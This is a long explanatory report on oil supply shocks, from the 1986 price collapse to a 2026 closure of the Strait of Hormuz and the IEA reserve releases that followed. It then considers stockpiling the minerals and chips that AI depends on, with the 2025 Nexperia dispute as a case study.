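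Saudi Arabia made the deepest cuts. Its output fell by more than 60 percent from the 1979 level, to less than 3 million barrels a day in the summer of 1985, while other OPEC members exceeded their quotas. The Saudis then stopped supporting the price. They and their neighbours raised production, and many OPEC countries adopted "netback" contracts, which set the price of crude according to what refiners earned from the finished products. These contracts guaranteed refiners a margin, so they could buy more without worrying that the price would fall.

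OPEC's output rose by about 4 million barrels a day between August 1985 and mid-1986, and the price fell by more than half, to about $12. Gately used a model of the oil market to explain why the Saudis accepted the lower price. At $18 a barrel, Saudi Arabia and its closest allies would have earned about as much in 1986 as at $26, because they could sell much more. At $10, they would have lost almost 20 percent of their revenue. The other OPEC members were already producing closer to capacity and lost heavily.

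Almost no one predicted when the price of oil would fall. In March 1974 the economist Milton Friedman wrote that Arab producers could not keep oil at $10 for long, even if they stopped producing altogether. The price stayed above that level for more than a decade. Forecasters then made the opposite mistake and expected prices to stay high. In 1980 and 1981 a Stanford University group compared ten leading models of the oil market, and none showed a lower price in 2000 than in 1980 under any of the assumptions tested.

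Gately expected the price to return to its 1985 level within one to five years. Instead it stayed fairly low for more than a decade, according to the Bank of Canada's *Low for Longer?* (2016). The economist Morris Adelman had objected in a published comment that such forecasts treated oil as a fixed stock that was running out. He argued that better knowledge had more than made up for having to use poorer deposits, and what happened in the following years fit his argument better than the forecasts.

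### How cheap oil weakened the effort

The fall in price rewarded importers for using less oil, but it also gave them less reason to keep doing so. In 1986 the American government lowered the fuel-economy standard for cars from 27.5 to 26 miles per gallon to protect domestic manufacturers, and restored it only in 1990. French oil use fell by 5.6 percent a year from 1979 to 1985, but rose by 1.3 percent a year between 1986 and 1992, mainly because of transport.

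Producers outside OPEC also suffered. The oil industry laid off hundreds of thousands of workers, according to AAPG's *Crash of 86 left permanent scars* (2006). The West German government subsidised power companies to burn expensive domestic coal, and cheaper oil increased the subsidy.

Completed investments held up best. French reactors kept running because their fuel was cheap and closing them would not have recovered what EDF had spent to build them. Plans for cars not yet designed were easier to change.

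#### Synthetic fuels

The most ambitious American attempt to replace imported oil failed. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to subsidise the production of oil and gas from coal and shale. Its target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. The corporation was still far short of the first target when Congress abolished it in 1986.

Low oil prices ended the synthetic fuels programme, but the fuels had been too expensive even before prices fell. Cost estimates rose sharply in the late 1970s as engineers learned more about the technology. The Stanford group assumed that such alternatives would cost $60 a barrel in 1981 dollars, when imported oil cost about $37.

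Supporters could defend the subsidies as insurance against still higher oil prices. In principle, a substitute available at $60 stops oil from staying above $60 for long. But Gately pointed out that this would work only once there was enough capacity to produce the substitute, which might take three decades or more. A few subsidised plants would have provided useful experience but very little fuel in a crisis.

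#### Energy independence

In November 1973, President Nixon launched Project Independence to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980. Oil imports instead rose from about 6.2 million barrels a day in 1973 to more than 8 million in 1977.

Using less oil also did little to make the remaining users more flexible. Gately thought that in 1986 the West was only slightly less vulnerable to a major disruption than in 1979. Apart from power stations that could switch fuels, consumers were hardly better able to respond quickly to a price rise. Drivers with economical cars spent less on petrol but still could not switch to another fuel.

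Gately also described how OPEC could exploit this by raising the price abruptly while consumers had no alternative, then cutting it when new supplies and lower demand threatened its market. OPEC could repeat the cycle "as long as the world had a short memory". He doubted that producers wanted such large swings, and it is not clear that OPEC could have controlled them.

Importers can weaken this strategy by taxing oil, so that consumers still have a reason to use less when the world price falls. In 1985 taxes made up about 30 percent of the price of heavy fuel oil for French power stations, the highest share among the five countries that Hawk and Schipper studied.

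## The 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz

In 2026 the defences that importers built after 1973 faced their largest test yet. On 28 February the United States and Israel began an air war against Iran, which retaliated by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through it, roughly a fifth of world consumption. By the end of October the Middle East had lost 2.8 billion barrels of supply, according to an IEA estimate cited in International Business Times' *Iran War Wipes Out 2.8 Billion Barrels Of Oil Supply* (2026). That averages about 11 million barrels a day, or 11 percent of pre-war world consumption, whereas the Arab production cuts of November 1973 removed 7.5 percent of world output.

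### Closure, reopening and renewed attacks

Iran halted most traffic through the strait without intercepting every ship. Its Revolutionary Guards warned ships by radio to stay out, attacked several tankers in the first days of March and later laid mines. Insurers withdrew the liability cover that shipowners needed, and most owners kept away. When the IEA met on 11 March, exports through the strait were below 10 percent of their pre-war level, according to Oil Review Middle East's *IEA Member countries to release emergency reserves* (2026).

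A ceasefire on 8 April did little to restore traffic. Peace talks failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iranian ports. Iran reopened the strait on 17 April, but only 13 tankers got through before it closed the strait again the next day. Magdy and Metz (2026) reported in *Iran closes Strait again* that Iran did so because the United States would not lift its blockade.

On 17 June President Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war. Fishman, Ewers and Boot (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz Already Faces a Tough Recovery*, describe it as mainly a deal to reopen the strait. The United States offered relief from sanctions, and Iran promised ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days. They think Washington agreed partly because the closure was running down oil stocks around the world, and partly because it had no easy way to force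 the strait open. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, estimated that forcing it open would take an aircraft carrier, a dozen cruisers and destroyers, and 5,000 to 10,000 troops around the Iranian shore. Even then, one drone strike on a merchant ship might frighten shipowners away.

Iran won a more valuable concession in 108 days than the Arab producers won in five months, but kept it for only three weeks. Iran attacked ships that ignored its rules for using the strait, the United States restored the sanctions on 7 July, and the fighting resumed. Twenty-two ships crossed the strait on 9 July, compared with 147 on the day before the war (Michigan Public, 2026). The United States renewed its blockade a few days later.

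| Date | State of the strait | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 28 February | Open | About 140 ships and 20 million barrels of oil a day |
| Mid-March | Closed to most ships | Oil exports below 10% of the pre-war level |
| 17–18 April | Open for about a day | 13 tankers in all |
| Mid-June to early July | Partly open under the memorandum | Recovering, with occasional attacks |
| 9 July | Attacks resumed | 22 ships |
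| October | Closed to normal traffic | 11.8 million barrels of oil a day |
| Early December | Closed to normal traffic | About 8 visible ships a day |

The October figure, nearly 60 percent of the pre-war flow, comes from the IEA's monthly report, as summarised by Waters in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*. The December figure looks far worse because it counts only ships that broadcast their position. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported on 3 December that ships were using a narrow corridor off Oman and that at least 25 were anchored indefinitely near an Iranian island.

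Many tankers now switch off their transponders to avoid attack. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) described the practice in September, when only a dozen commodity ships visibly crossed in a weekend. These "dark crossings" have let exports recover without a settlement, but they are dangerous. Attacks on tankers surged in early October, and only seven commodity ships visibly crossed on the 6th, according to The National's *Hormuz traffic hits lowest level in two months as tanker attacks surge* (2026).

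### Passage for friendly countries

Iran tried to exempt friendly countries, much as the Arab producers had. On 5 March the Revolutionary Guards said they were barring only ships linked to the United States, Israel, Europe and their supporters, according to S&P Global's *Iran says targeting Western-linked ships at Hormuz, denies full closure* (2026). Ten days later Iran's foreign ministry promised safe passage to "non-hostile vessels" that coordinated their voyages with Tehran, The Insider reported. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, named China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan as friends.

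Some ships from countries friendly to Iran got through. The tracking firm Windward saw at least five pass through Iranian waters on 15 and 16 March, according to The Brussels Times' *Iran allows ships from 'allied nations' through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Malaysia freed seven stranded ships in early April after talks between its leaders and Iran's. Indonesia secured passage for two ships carrying Saudi crude, according to The New Arab's *Which countries has Iran allowed to pass through Strait of Hormuz?* Eleven ships linked to China had crossed by mid-March, but most were cargo carriers rather than tankers.

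These numbers are tiny beside normal traffic. Argus Media tracked only two ships a day on 24 and 25 March, after Iran had published its offer. Araghchi conceded that some owners stayed away because the route was unsafe and others because they could not get insurance. Permission did not guarantee safety. On 18 April Iranian gunboats fired on an Indian supertanker that had clearance to cross, and in early May a projectile hit a Chinese-owned tanker off the United Arab Emirates.

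In 1973 tankers could safely deliver Arab oil to friendly countries, although oil companies spread the losses among importers by rerouting supplies. In 2026 the exemption for friendly countries hardly worked, so friendly and hostile countries both lost most of their Gulf oil. Asian importers lost the most because they had bought more than four-fifths of the crude that passed through the strait.

Exempting China on a large scale would also have helped Iran's enemies, because China would have needed less oil from Brazil or West Africa, leaving more for other importers.

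#### Blocking a route and withholding oil

In 1973 the Arab producers kept their own oil in the ground, whereas in 2026 Iran mostly blocked oil that belonged to Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Kuwait and the Emirates. These exporters wanted to sell, so they worked with importers to find ways around the strait. Importers had no such help in 1973, because the biggest exporters were cutting production.

Keeping the strait closed was also harder than holding back oil production. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait only had to pump less, and the higher price more than made up for the lost sales. Iran had to keep threatening ships while American aircraft bombed its coast and the US Navy blockaded its ports. Iran also hoped to earn money from the strait. It demanded that ships use routes it chose, pay fees and carry transit certificates, according to PBS, and in May it set up an agency to run the system. Iranian officials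 believed the fees could bring in up to $40 billion a year, about as much as the country's oil exports, Fishman and colleagues write. That gives Iran a strong reason to keep control of the strait even after the war.

### The release of 400 million barrels

On 11 March, twelve days into the war, the IEA's 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, more than twice the 182.7 million they had released after Russia invaded Ukraine. The decision was unanimous and was their sixth collective action, according to Fontemaggi, Smolchenko and colleagues (2026). The members did not activate the treaty's formula for sharing oil.

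When governments submitted detailed plans, the total rose to 426 million barrels. The country list published by the IEA (2026) gives these regional totals.

| Region | Million barrels | Largest contributors | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 200 | United States 172, Canada 24 | End of March |
| Europe | 118 | Germany 20, France 15, Britain 14 | End of March |
| Asia and Oceania | 109 | Japan 80, South Korea 23 | Immediately |

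About 28 million barrels of this was extra production, promised mainly by Canada, rather than stored oil. Another 119 million came from lowering the stocks that companies had to hold. The Americas offered crude, while about two-thirds of the European contribution was refined fuel.

The announcement did not bring the price of oil down. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, had passed $100 a barrel on 8 March for the first time in four years, and it was still above $100 on 16 March, according to 2 News. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said the release had restrained the increase and called it a "buffer for now". He added that member governments could still draw on 1.4 billion barrels.

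The low daily rate of release explains much of the market's doubt. By early October members had released about 300 million barrels in some 200 days, or 1.5 million a day, while the Middle East was losing more than seven times as much. The full 400 million barrels is one-seventh of the 2.8 billion lost by the end of October. Even if members could have released all of the roughly 1.8 billion barrels they held in March, they would have fallen about a billion short.

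A release can lower the price even if it leaves most of the shortage in place. The method Harris and Wolfram applied to the 2022 release gives a rough estimate of the effect. An extra 1.5 million barrels a day was about 1.4 percent of world supply, so with an elasticity between −0.08 and −0.20, the price would have been 7 to 18 percent lower than without it. With oil at $100 a barrel, every importer would have saved $7 to $18 a barrel. The estimate depends on the same assumptions as before, including that companies did not store the released oil themselves.

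#### The American reserve

The United States planned to deliver its 172 million barrels over about 120 days, or 1.4 million barrels a day. Offshore Technology (2026) reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, expected to replace the oil within a year. The expected date later moved to 2028.

Fortune reported that the reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels by 12 October. It had held more in January 1983, when the government was still filling it for the first time. The law forbids sales for lesser shortages when the reserve is below a set level, and it was now only 32 million barrels above that level. The president could still order a full emergency release, but there was much less oil left to release.

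#### The October agreement

By autumn members were under pressure to release the rest faster. On 2 October the G7 agreed to release 100 million barrels of crude and diesel. According to *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026), Trump had warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless the others put more of their own diesel on the market. The G7 also pledged not to restrict energy exports to one another. Five days later the IEA agreed to speed up its March release and put diesel first.

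Analysts and some governments doubted that all of the 100 million barrels were additional. About that much of the March release was still undelivered. In November the IEA said that 71 million barrels would reach the market by the end of February 2027.

The G7's export pledge may matter more in a future crisis. In 1973 the Dutch threatened to restrict energy exports to their allies. In 2026 the G7's largest oil producer made the threat, and the other members responded with oil from their own stocks. The pledge kept fuel moving between allies that autumn, but it is only a political promise, and the G7 includes only seven of the IEA's 32 members.

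### What made up for the lost oil

The strait would normally have carried about 4.9 billion barrels between the start of the war and the end of October, at 20 million barrels a day. The loss was limited to 2.8 billion because roughly 2 billion still reached buyers by pipeline, on tankers that crossed with their transponders off, or during the weeks when the strait was partly open.

Among the Gulf exporters, Saudi Arabia gained most from having a pipeline that bypassed the strait. Its East–West line runs to the Red Sea and was carrying about 4 million barrels a day in November. The line had been built decades earlier, so Saudi Arabia could redirect exports within weeks. The Emirates have a shorter line to Fujairah, outside the strait, and Iraq sent some oil through Turkey. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain had no such route. Pipelines can also be attacked, and International Business Times reported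 that Yemen's Houthi movement claimed drone attacks on the Saudi line in November.

#### A rough account of the shortage

The IEA's November figures, which mostly compare 2026 with 2025, show roughly how the world made up for the lost oil. According to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), world supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, and in October it was 2.9 million lower. The shortfall totals about 1.8 billion barrels, a billion less than the loss from the Middle East. The difference arose because other producers had raised their output and Gulf production had also grown in the months before the war.

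In the second quarter, oil consumption was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, and in the third it was 3.8 million lower. The IEA expected a fall of 2.7 million in the fourth. Lower consumption saved about 890 million barrels from April to October. World stocks fell by 462 million barrels, according to *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (Cui, 2026), a Chinese news report on the IEA's figures.

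| What made up for the loss | Million barrels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in production since 2025 | 1,000 | 36% |
| Lower consumption, April to October | 890 | 32% |
| Public and private stocks | 460 | 16% |
| Surplus before the war, lower consumption in March, and errors | 450 | 16% |

The last row is the remainder, but a large pre-war surplus is plausible. The IEA said in May that the market had been oversupplied when the war began, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA*. Importers had no such surplus in 1973, when the market was already tight.

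Stocks helped most in March and April, when they fell by 250 million barrels, or 4 million a day. From May to September they fell by an average of only 1.7 million a day. Much of the early oil came from companies, because American and European governments began releasing theirs only at the end of March. In the first two months stocks covered perhaps a third of the loss, which gave exporters time to redirect oil and other producers time to pump more. No other response could have worked as quickly, but stocks could not have kept falling at that rate for long.

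Lower consumption lasted longer and did more harm. World consumption fell by nearly 5 percent in the second quarter. Some of the fall came from government demand restraint, but the IEA's totals do not separate this from fuel that people could not find or afford. OE Digital's *IEA Cuts Oil Demand, Supply Outlook Amid Iran War* (2026) reports that in April the IEA called the process "demand destruction" and found the deepest cuts in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Factory closures for lack of fuel and a switch to electric cars both reduce oil use, but only the switch protects a country against a cut-off.

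#### Prices

Brent peaked at $126 a barrel in the spring and fell to near its pre-war level by early July, when traders expected the memorandum to hold. It rose again after the truce collapsed. It was $95.71 on 13 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026), and closed at $91.95 five days later.

The oil price never came close to quadrupling as it had in 1973–74, although the world lost more oil. Stocks and the earlier surplus probably explain part of the difference. Gulf governments had set the price in 1973, but in 2026 exporters were trying to sell as much as possible and could not set it, which probably also kept the price down.

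World oil supply exceeded demand in October for the first time since the war began, and stocks rose by 52 million barrels. The increase was in oil at sea, while stocks on land were still falling.

### The diesel shortage

Diesel remained scarce in the autumn even as crude oil became easier to find. The wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries, and attacks on Russia's oil industry reduced its diesel exports while the Gulf's were also down. By October diesel was selling at record prices in many countries. Lorries, farm machinery and trains run on it, so the shortage raised the cost of moving almost everything else.

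The responses that worked for crude did much less for diesel. The Gulf's bypass pipelines carry crude, so they could not replace the refined fuel that used to leave by ship. The American reserve holds only crude, a weakness that Hurricane Katrina had already exposed. Many of the damaged refineries had supplied export markets.

European and Asian members were better prepared because their stocks include refined products. But only 125 million of the 426 million barrels promised in March were products. Of the 71 million barrels still due in November, 15 million were diesel, or about 140,000 barrels a day if spread over the three and a half months to the end of February. The IEA hoped this diesel would cover the shortfall until refineries recovered. It could help a few countries through the winter, but it was far too little to bring the world price back to normal.

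### Importers outside the IEA

China had been getting a third of its oil through the strait, but it entered the crisis with about a billion barrels in reserve, enough for a few months. Many poorer importers had very small reserves. In Hanoi, motorcyclists were queuing for petrol by 10 March, less than two weeks after the first strikes.

These countries benefited from the IEA release only through the world price. IEA members had no obligation to sell them oil, and a discount of about $10 helps little if the cargo is still too expensive or the fuel has gone to a richer buyer. They could also negotiate with Iran, as Malaysia and Indonesia did to free several ships. Those talks cost far less than a reserve, but a handful of cargoes could not replace regular deliveries, and Iran could withdraw its permission at any time.

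Food was a larger problem than fuel for the poorest countries. Up to 30 percent of the world's traded fertiliser normally passes through the strait. By July the war had left 45 million more people acutely short of food, according to Fishman and colleagues, and Sudan, South Sudan and Somalia were at risk of famine. The United Nations had drawn up a plan in March to give fertiliser ships priority, but the United States and Iran had not yet let it operate. The poorest countries had no emergency stocks of fertiliser, and farmers who miss a planting season cannot make up for it later.

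Natural gas importers were in a similar position. About a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas came through the strait, and there is no pipeline to carry it around the strait. The damage to Qatar's main plant may take up to five years to repair. The closure also interrupted supplies of other Gulf exports, including aluminium and the helium that chipmakers use.

### New stocks and new investment

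After the June memorandum, buyers in China moved quickly to secure returning Gulf oil, while many in India kept other options open. Fishman and colleagues expected other importers to add storage and build larger reserves if Iran kept attacking ships. Importers that refill their reserves at the same time will push up the price for one another, as they did in 1979.

The oil market should have room for some refilling of storage in 2027. The IEA expects supply of 108.1 million barrels a day and demand of about 104.3 million, a surplus of 3.8 million. Replacing the 462 million barrels the world has used from storage would take 1.3 million a day for a year, about a third of that surplus. But the IEA assumes that Gulf output will rise by more than 5 million barrels a day, which attacks on ships could easily prevent. Governments that need to rebuild their reserves have reason to buy gradually and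 to stop if the strait closes again.

Energy companies also changed their plans. The IEA expects investment in oil to fall below $500 billion in 2026 while investment in gas reaches $330 billion (*Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, 2026). Importers were also turning to energy they could produce at home. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the shock is speeding up the switch to electricity, which lets countries replace oil with whatever energy source their power stations use.

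The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November, includes a scenario in which shipping through Hormuz stays risky for years. In that scenario, the world's need for oil from the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and under 2 million in 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). If that happened, Iran would have destroyed most of the strait's value as a chokepoint within a decade, much as OPEC lost half its market after the price rises of the 1970s.

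A smaller change is more likely if the danger passes. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) notes that four of the outlook's five scenarios show only modest reductions in fossil fuel use. Governments relaxed their efforts after 1986 because oil was cheap, and a glut in 2027 could lead them to do so again. Enlarging the pipelines around the strait would be harder to reverse, because once Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have paid for the work, they can use the pipelines in any later closure, whatever the price of oil.

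## Stockpiling the minerals and chips that AI depends on

During the 2026 oil crisis, emergency stocks gave importers time to find other supplies. Some governments now want similar protection for the materials AI depends on, especially since 2025, when China restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals used in strong magnets. Oil is a single, nearly fungible liquid that keeps for decades in a salt cavern, but an AI chip depends on dozens of refined materials, machines that only one company makes, and factories that only a few companies can run.

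### From refined minerals to finished chips

Making an AI chip starts with refined silicon and smaller amounts of metals such as gallium. Lithography machines print the processor's circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Packaging plants then join the processor to the memory, seal them and test the result.

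| Step | Leading supplier | Approximate share | How well it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined gallium and rare earths | China | Over 90% | Well, in most forms |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | All | Badly, though buyers can store spare parts |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan (TSMC) | Large majority | Not at all, because it is a service |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Large majority | For a short time |
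| Design and sale of AI chips | United States (led by Nvidia) | Large majority | Badly |

China is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks closely, with an average share of about 70 percent. More than half of the 20 are already under some form of export control.

### Which materials can be stored

In January 2026 the IEA published an analysis of more than 30 forms of these minerals. It judges which ones a government should stockpile by how likely the supply is to fail, whether buyers have alternatives, how important the uses are and how easily the material can be stored.

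Gallium is a strong candidate for stockpiling because China refines over 90 percent of it and chipmakers need it. Producers recover it mainly as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, so a higher gallium price does little to increase output. It is also fairly easy to store, although it melts at about 30°C, so a warm warehouse would need cooling. Lithium hydroxide, a battery material, is harder to store because it absorbs moisture and lasts only about six months. Lithium carbonate keeps much longer.

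The IEA advises governments to store a material in the form they import, provided their industries can use it without further processing abroad. A country with no magnet factories gains little from stockpiling rare-earth oxide, because it would have to send the oxide abroad to be made into magnets, perhaps to the country that had cut off its supply.

Helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers, is one of the hardest inputs to store. Liquid helium slowly boils away even in insulated containers, so a chipmaker cannot simply keep a year's supply. Qatar was one of the two largest producers until the closure of the Strait of Hormuz interrupted its exports. Chipmakers can recycle some helium and buy more from the United States, the other large producer, so losing Gulf helium would not necessarily reduce chip output by the same proportion. But reopening the strait would probably not restore all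 of Qatar's supply, because helium is a by-product of gas processing and the war damaged Qatar's gas industry.

#### What mineral stocks cost

The IEA estimated the combined cost to all its members of storing six months of their "exposed" imports, meaning those from the largest supplier.

| Material | Net operating cost |
|---|---|
| Gallium metal | About $800,000 |
| Rare-earth magnets | Almost $90 million |
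| Lithium hydroxide | Just under $300 million |

These figures leave out the purchase price, because the owner gets most of that money back when it sells the material. The remaining cost is:

operating cost = financing + warehousing + loss on resale + transport, waste and administration

Suppose a government borrows $100 million at 4 percent a year to buy a metal and holds it for two years. It pays about $8 million in interest. If the warehouse costs $1 million and the old metal sells for 5 percent less than new metal, the total cost is about $14 million, ignoring smaller items.

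Governments are well suited to stockpiling valuable metals such as gallium, because financing is the largest cost and governments can borrow cheaply. Magnets are often better left to companies, since each customer needs particular shapes and compositions. A company can also use its oldest magnets first and replace them, which avoids reselling them at a loss.

The estimates use 2024 data, so they may be too low for a government that starts buying after a dispute has begun. Prices may already have risen by then, and the main supplier may refuse to sell.

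### Chips, machines and spare parts

AI chips are much more expensive to store than the metal because they lose value quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that new chips do twice as much work for the same price every two years. A government that stored $100 million worth of chips for two years could then sell them for only about $50 million. With the same $9 million for interest and warehousing, the total cost would be $59 million, more than four times the cost of storing the metal.

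A useful reserve would also be very large. Leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and data centres use thousands of them. Different companies' chips need different software and often different servers, cooling and network equipment, so a data centre built for Nvidia's chips cannot simply switch to Google's. The reserve would need to include several designs, and its managers would have to guess which ones companies would need. A stockpile of unused chips could also make an AI treaty harder to verify.

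Unlike oil, chips are not consumed by use, so installed chips keep working if deliveries stop. A company with spare chips is therefore usually better off running them than storing them, and in an emergency it can switch them to more important work.

Chip factories are more exposed, because their machines need regular maintenance. A factory can store the parts that wear out, though few buyers would leave an advanced lithography machine unused in a warehouse. A factory with 20 machines that each need a certain part replaced every two years, on average, uses ten of these parts a year, so five spares last about six months. After that, it loses a machine about every five weeks at first, although engineers can slow the decline by taking parts from stopped machines.

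If only the manufacturer's engineers know how to fit and adjust spare parts, a chokepoint holder could reduce a factory's output by withdrawing engineers and software support, even if the factory had plenty of spares. Training local staff may therefore be as useful as buying more parts.

### The Nexperia dispute of 2025

In October 2025 carmakers found that they had few simple chips in stock. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic components such as diodes and transistors for car parts including airbags and electric windows. It produces 110 billion a year and meets 40 percent of the European car industry's needs, according to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025). Its annual revenue of about $2 billion implies an average price of less than two cents a chip.

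Wingtech, a Chinese company with some state ownership, had bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia still made chips in Europe, but it sent 70 to 80 percent of its output to China for processing, testing and packaging, according to the BBC's *Battle over Chinese chip maker rocks global car industry*. Most of its shipments went through one plant in Dongguan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | The United States extends its export restrictions on Wingtech to the company's subsidiaries |
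| 30 September | The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, takes power to block decisions at Nexperia |
| 4 October | China stops exports from the Dongguan plant |
| 9 October | Nexperia warns carmakers that it can no longer fully guarantee supplies |
| 30 October | Presidents Trump and Xi agree a truce, and Washington suspends the new rule for a year |
| 9 November | China lifts its export ban |
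| 19 November | Karremans suspends his order |
| Late November | Deliveries to important customers resume |

Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says he feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving assets, money and technology abroad. A court separately suspended Zhang and placed almost all of Wingtech's Nexperia shares under a trustee. The Dutch government denied acting under foreign pressure. But the BBC reported that court papers show officials had told Nexperia it would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to escape the American restrictions.

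None of this gave the Dutch any power over the Dongguan plant. *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again?* (Reuters, 2025) quotes Li Xing, a Chinese academic, as saying that the Dutch had "only" taken over "an office building".

#### Stocks and damage

Carmakers had increased their stocks after the pandemic chip shortages, according to Bloomberg's *Carmakers Push to Secure Chips as China Trade Spat Escalates* (2025), but not by enough. On 16 October the European carmakers' association, ACEA, said stocks of Nexperia chips would generally last "only a few weeks", while approving new suppliers and building up production would take "several months" (European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*). A week later CLEPA (2025), which represents European car-parts makers, warned that the shortage could affect output within days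 and blamed years of decisions that had left Europe without enough chip-packaging capacity.

Nissan cut production of its best-selling Rogue, and the German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at its factories. Honda stopped work at a Mexican plant in late October. The company expected chip shortages to cost it 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) in the year to March 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). SemiMedia reported that Honda also expected to sell about 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America. Bosch and three other suppliers were days from halting some production when China began to let exports resume.

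Infineon, NXP and Texas Instruments make chips similar to Nexperia's, but manufacturers have to test each replacement because chips that look identical can behave differently in a vehicle. Reuters reported that this could take the German supplier Hella up to a year. In 1973, by contrast, oil companies could reroute a tanker without their customers having to test the fuel.

Toyota was better prepared because it had told its suppliers, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, to keep several months' worth of chips. China's ban lasted 36 days, and important customers were receiving chips again within about eight weeks of its start, so a three-month stock would have been enough for most buyers. Such a stock would also have been cheap. Bosch was buying €200 million of Nexperia products a year, so three months' supply would have cost about €50 million. If storage and financing came to 10 percent of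 that a year, holding the stock would have cost Bosch €5 million annually.

Low prices also gave companies little reason to think about the risk. One European carmaker told Reuters that it did not normally arrange alternatives because the chips were so cheap and easy to buy.

#### A partial settlement

China got the Dutch order suspended 46 days after stopping exports, and the car industry's losses probably helped. But China had lifted its ban ten days before the suspension, after the American concession, so the Dutch decision alone did not end the shortage. China also did not get everything it wanted, because the court did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech.

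The company has since split in practice. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

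Each half has tried to replace what the other used to supply. The Dutch side has invested in its own factories and hired outside manufacturers. The Chinese side lost its supply of European wafers. Its top executive said it reached mass production on larger wafers in less than 11 months, according to *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-owned China Daily. That is far faster than most responses to the 1973 embargo, but these are simple chips made with old technology, and replacing a supplier of advanced AI chips would take much longer.

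Wingtech is suing Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and to regain control of the company. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others in the Netherlands (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)). In November 2026 the Dutch court barred Wingtech from obstructing Nexperia's business, with penalties of up to €300 million.

AI demand has meanwhile made these simple chips scarcer. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said that month that the company was "totally oversubscribed". Some of its competitors had moved capacity to more profitable products for data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). If China stopped exports again, carmakers would find it harder to get replacements than they did in 2025.

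### Existing mineral reserves

Most of today's strategic mineral stocks belong to governments. In Japan, a public agency called JOGMEC holds stocks that it can supply to Japanese industry in a disruption. It also finances mining and processing projects, which addresses the cause of shortages. South Korea divides the job between two agencies. In the United States, the Defense Logistics Agency manages the National Defense Stockpile. China has large reserves, some held by the government and some by companies.

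#### Project Vault

In early 2026 the Trump administration announced a $12 billion reserve called Project Vault for civilian manufacturers. The Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, designed it, and a new company, VaultCo, runs it. In July the administration chose Brett Lambert, a former Defense Department official, to lead the effort.

The project is still at an early stage. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that in September the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria committed $1 billion to buying and storing minerals. At least part of this is public money, since the Export-Import Bank committed $500 million to Glencore, according to *Glencore to help build US minerals stockpile with $500M government financing* (Jamasmie, 2026).

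In October Lambert said VaultCo would probably soon announce loans of several hundred million dollars, perhaps as much as $1 billion, to manufacturers that wanted to use the reserve. The first group would include more than a dozen companies, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府关键矿产储备计划迈出关键一步！首批美国制造商将获最高10亿美元贷款* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

Manufacturers apply for the minerals they want, so the reserve is more likely to contain materials they can use. But they may ask for too little, for the same reasons that oil companies store too little. A small company that cannot afford the loan may get no protection.

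#### The IEA programme

The IEA's *Critical Minerals Security Programme* is the closest minerals equivalent to the oil-sharing agreement, but it is much weaker. The IEA monitors markets, advises governments on stockpiling and runs exercises that simulate a shortage. It held one on graphite in 2024 and another on rare earths in 2025. It is also working with members on a procedure for responding to emergencies.

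The programme has no stockpile of its own. It helps countries that choose to build stocks, but unlike the oil treaty it does not oblige them to hold or share any. In a minerals emergency today, the IEA could quickly tell its members which materials were scarce, but a country without stocks would depend on its allies' willingness to share theirs.

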